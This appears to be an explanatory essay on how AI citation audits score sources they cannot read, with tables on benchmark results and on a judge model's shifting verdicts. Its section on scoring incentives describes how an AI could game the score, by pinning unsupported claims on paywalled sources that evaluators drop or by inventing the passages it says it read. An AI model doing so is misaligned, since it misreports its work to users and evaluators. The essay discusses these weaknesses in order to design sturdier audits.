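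For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but factual support ranged from 39 to 77 percent. The program runs all three tests on every citation, so a failed link presumably scores 0 for factual support too. On that assumption, the published factual support figures are the lowest possible scores, and adding the share of failed links gives the highest.

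| Model | Links that failed | Factual support as published | With failed links dropped | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7% | 38.9% | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.2% | 34.3% | 42.5% | 53.5% |
| OSS-120B | 16.1% | 24.4% | 29.1% | 40.5% |

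The rule for unread sources lowers the commercial models' scores by at most six percentage points, so failed links can't explain their low factual scores. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first under any rule. The rule has a large effect on two of the three open models, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, but no effect on the third, Pixtral Large, because all its links worked. Llama 4 Maverick appears to be 14 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their ranges overlap, so the unread sources could reverse their order.

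The same reasoning supports another of the paper's findings. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. At the higher limit, 99 percent of GPT-5.4's links still worked, so failed links account for almost none of its decline.

These ranges cover only the failures the program recognised. A paywalled article's preview page can pass the link test and then score 0 because the relevant passage is missing. The paper also doesn't separate claims the judge was uncertain about from claims the source contradicted or omitted. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore be unresolved, and the highest possible scores in the table may be too low.

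*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) builds on the same method and makes this problem worse. The study passes any link that returns code 200, then has the judge assign 0 to facts that are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable". A login page can therefore count as a working link and also as a source that doesn't support the claim.

The study compared eight models as judges on 624 citations in one report that the researchers had deliberately filled with errors. People reviewed all the reference verdicts. Depending on the model, the judges rejected 18 to 47 percent of the citations whose facts the source supported. A low factual score can therefore result from an overly strict judge as well as from an unread page or the AI's own errors.

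Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, fetch each cited page with Jina Reader. A language model then chooses between "support" and "not support". *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formula for citation accuracy, which is the number of supported claim-and-link pairs divided by the number of unique pairs in each task, averaged across tasks. Taken literally, the formula counts a page that Jina Reader couldn't fetch as a failure, unless a program removes the pair before the division.

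That choice could change the ranking. Perplexity's research agent scored 90.2 percent in the original test and Google's scored 81.4. The difference would disappear if, in 9 percent of its pairs, Google's agent had correctly used pages that Jina couldn't open. *deep research bench*, an unofficial copy of the project's code page, warns that some links fail in Jina or return different content from what the companies' own systems retrieve, and advises caution with the results.

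Wu and colleagues report the share of working addresses separately, but unread sources still affect their support score. They download only pages that return code 200 and exclude about 1 percent of those because the text is too long for the judge. A statement counts as supported if any source in the same answer supports it, so a statement whose only supporting source is unread counts as unsupported.

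Unread sources had little effect on the score of GPT-4 with web search, because nearly all the URLs it cited worked and only 3.4 percent of them were on sites with paywalls. About 30 percent of its statements lacked support, and paywalls would probably explain only a small part of that even if they had blocked every page on those sites.

A failed fetch can also cause a correct claim to be labelled "fabrication", a much more serious charge than "not supported". *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with the documents that an agent retrieved while working. It calls an error misattribution if a document the agent didn't cite supports the claim, and fabrication if no recorded document does. This distinction is useful when the record is complete, but if the only supporting document is missing, a correct claim is counted as fabrication.

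### Evaluations that drop unread sources or give them a label

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses Jina Reader, which returned an error for roughly 15 percent of addresses because the page was paywalled or unavailable. *DeepTRACE* excludes these sources from any calculation that needs the full text, on the grounds that users probably couldn't open them either.

That reason is weak for an audit. A user with a library card might be able to open the article, and whether the source supports the claim doesn't depend on who can read it. Invented addresses also go unpenalized under the rule, because a page that never existed is unavailable too. Rao and colleagues used a narrower exclusion, in which only 403 responses were not counted as failures.

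The paper reports citation accuracy between 40 and 80 percent, depending on the system. If 15 percent of a system's citations led to unread pages, a score of 80 percent would mean that 68 percent of all its citations were supported and 15 percent were unknown, for a true rate between 68 and 83 percent. A score of 40 percent would mean a true rate between 34 and 49 percent. The researchers give the 15 percent figure only for all the systems combined, so a reader can't calculate the range for any one of them.

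Dropping a source can also worsen an AI's score. *DeepTRACE* counts how many statements have no support in any listed source. If the dropped article was the only one that supported a statement, that statement would look unsupported. So dropping one source can raise both a system's citation accuracy and its count of unsupported statements.

A third label avoids forcing unread sources into either group. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) searches for outside evidence about each statement and labels it "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". These labels describe whether the statement is true, not whether the cited source supports it. An attribution audit could also use three labels, provided the evaluator publishes the number of unknowns and includes them in the final score.

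### When a judge changes its mind about "unverifiable"

A separate "unverifiable" label is only useful if the verifier applies it consistently. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether citations were real, fabricated or unverifiable. A database lookup had already classified all 6,852 citations in one set as real, but the model labeled 188 unverifiable, at least 23.9 percent of those 188 because a site refused access.

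| Subject | Citations | Unverifiable | Of those, access refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3,493 | 75 (2.1%) | 12 |
| Medical | 2,786 | 101 (3.6%) | 27 |
| Legal | 573 | 12 | 6 |

Recorded refusals account for about two fifths of the difference between the medical and academic rates. Counting unverifiable citations as fabricated would therefore make AI look less reliable in medicine partly because medical publishers restrict access. The 12 legal cases are too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

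A larger set contained 31,980 citations that the lookup had labelled fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi divided the run into three stretches because the judge's behaviour changed twice. The last column shows the possible share of fabricated citations if the judge's other verdicts were correct.

| Stretch | Citations | Fabricated | Unverifiable | Possible share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
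| Early | 16,500 | 36.9% | 16.7% | 36.9–53.6% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 49.1% | 13.8% | 49.1–62.9% |
| Late | 7,980 | 49.8% | 7.1% | 49.8–56.9% |

The share of citations judged unverifiable fell from 16.73 to 7.06 percent, but the kinds of citation stayed almost the same, so the change came from the judge. Naboulsi couldn't establish why the judge changed. In the middle stretch, the judge recorded no checking for 12.9 percent of citations. That share later returned to about 1 percent, but the verdicts didn't go back to their earlier pattern.

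Given the ranges, the true share of fabricated citations could have been the same in all three stretches, between 49.8 and 53.6 percent, even though the "fabricated" column alone makes the late citations look much worse than the early ones.

Naboulsi also had the judge re-examine 250 citations from each of the first two stretches, with identical instructions. Among the early citations, 29 changed from unverifiable to fabricated, 3 changed from fabricated to unverifiable, and only 2 changed from unverifiable to real. Among those from the middle stretch, 14 changed from unverifiable to fabricated and 14 changed from unverifiable to real.

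The early group is not good evidence that unread citations are usually invented, because by the second check the judge was calling more citations fabricated in general. When Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand, about a fifth of those that the system had called fabricated were real. He was the only annotator, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed with him. Such disagreement seems most likely over whether a citation is "unverifiable" or "fabricated".

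His rules treat some unread citations as failures too. When the judge returned "unverifiable" for a citation in the larger set, the study kept the lookup's verdict, so a citation that was missing from the databases and that the judge couldn't access could remain "fabricated". For legal citations, however, the lookup recorded "unverifiable" if CourtListener had no match, which avoids the false flags that other verifiers raised on real legal citations.

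To check whether these choices affected his main result, Naboulsi repeated the analysis with every unverifiable citation counted as fabricated. He had found that asking for citations raised fabrication much more in models trained to follow instructions than in models without that training. The difference was 47.8 percentage points originally and 48.4 in the repeat. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on excluding unverifiable citations, although a full test would also count them all as real.

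### What each rule encourages an AI to cite

Developers can use the same scores to train a model, so the rule for unread sources may affect what the model learns to cite. If an unread source counts as a failure, the safest choice is to cite a freely accessible web page. An AI that learned about the wells from the paywalled 2021 review would score better by citing a free blog post that repeats the figure, because the verifier can open the post, even if the post leaves out the season and the type of well.

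Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites ban AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Penalising every unread source could therefore push an AI away from established newspapers and towards less reliable sources.

Excluding claims with unread sources can raise the score of an AI that cites sources the evaluator can't read. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims with open sources and 80 are supported, for a score of 80 percent. If it attributes 15 of the 20 unsupported claims to paywalled articles instead, the evaluator drops them and the score rises to 80 out of 85, or 94 percent, even though none of the claims has improved.

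Reporting a range makes this visible, since the second version would score between 80 and 95 percent with 15 sources unread. But a developer who advertised only the top of the range would still gain. Random checks remove most of that advantage. If a librarian obtained 5 of the 15 articles and none supported its claim, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt the other 10. For these checks to work, the AI must not be able to predict which articles the librarian will request.

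Evaluators could also require an AI that cites a closed source to save the passage it read. An honest AI with a publisher's licence could then get credit for using the better source. An AI could still invent the passage, so the random checks would have to continue.

There is some indirect evidence that scoring rules affect what AIs cite. Leung and colleagues warn that judges who reject good citations could train models to hedge too much or cite too little. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model to compare answers by surface features such as the number of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the instruction-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86 percent of pairs, almost entirely because that answer had more citations. Neither study trained a language model under different rules for unread sources, so the effect of those rules on what AIs cite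 is still a prediction.

An AI may also avoid closed sources for other reasons. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that obeys robots.txt and doesn't open pages behind paywalls or logins. The agent would score well under a rule that penalises unread sources, though it could miss the article that settles a question.

### What an audit record should hold

An evaluator who records why they could not access each source can recalculate the score under any of these rules. A useful record for the 2021 review would look like this.

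| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and source, as the AI gave them | "About 31 percent of farm wells exceed the nitrate limit"; the 2021 review |
| Route tried | Publisher's page, first with a simple program and then with a browser; searches for a free copy by title and DOI |
| Response | Code 200 both times, with the abstract and an offer to sell the article for 40 dollars; no free copy found |
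| Date | 5 October 2026, 14:10 |
| Version read | Publisher's abstract, with a saved copy |
| Verdict | Exists but unread |
| What would settle the case | The passage in the full article that gives the 31 percent, to see which wells it covers |

The last field turns an open question into a request that a librarian can fill.

The judge's records in Naboulsi's study lacked some of this information. They had no timestamps, so he had to use the order of entries in a file to infer when the judge's behaviour changed. The judge recorded refused access only in free text, so he could search for words that suggested a refusal but couldn't count every case. Recording a date and a reason from a fixed list would have avoided both problems.

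The record should also let other people challenge the verdict. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking research reports, publishes each claim with the report it came from, its current label and the reasons for that label. Its creators plan to correct labels as better verifiers appear. An audit could likewise correct its verdict when someone obtains a missing source, keeping the old verdict and its date beside the new one.

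### Passing a claim to a person

An automated auditor that runs while the AI is writing can't wait three days for a library to supply a source. It can set a time limit for each source, try the permitted routes and then mark the claim "unresolved" with the reason. The reader would see something like "The source exists, but only its abstract has been read". The auditor would send the full record to a person who has more time and better access.

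The AI can revise the sentence while it waits for someone to read the article. For the wells claim, it could write "The abstract of a 2021 review gives a figure of 31 percent" and leave out the type of well. If a county were about to close wells because of the claim, the system should hold the sentence back until that person replied. *VeriTrace* similarly recommends that people check its agent's reports before anyone uses them in medicine, law or finance.

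The person checking a claim has to be able to get the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that users may lack database access, time, language skills or knowledge of the subject. They may therefore be unable to follow a warning label's advice to check for themselves. The program should send a paywalled article to a librarian, a German report to someone who reads German and an unscanned memo to the archive that holds it.

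People can't check everything. If 30 of a report's 100 sources are unread, checking those 30 at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. The auditor can start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many have support. That estimate should come from the random sample alone, because the claims checked first may not be typical of the others.
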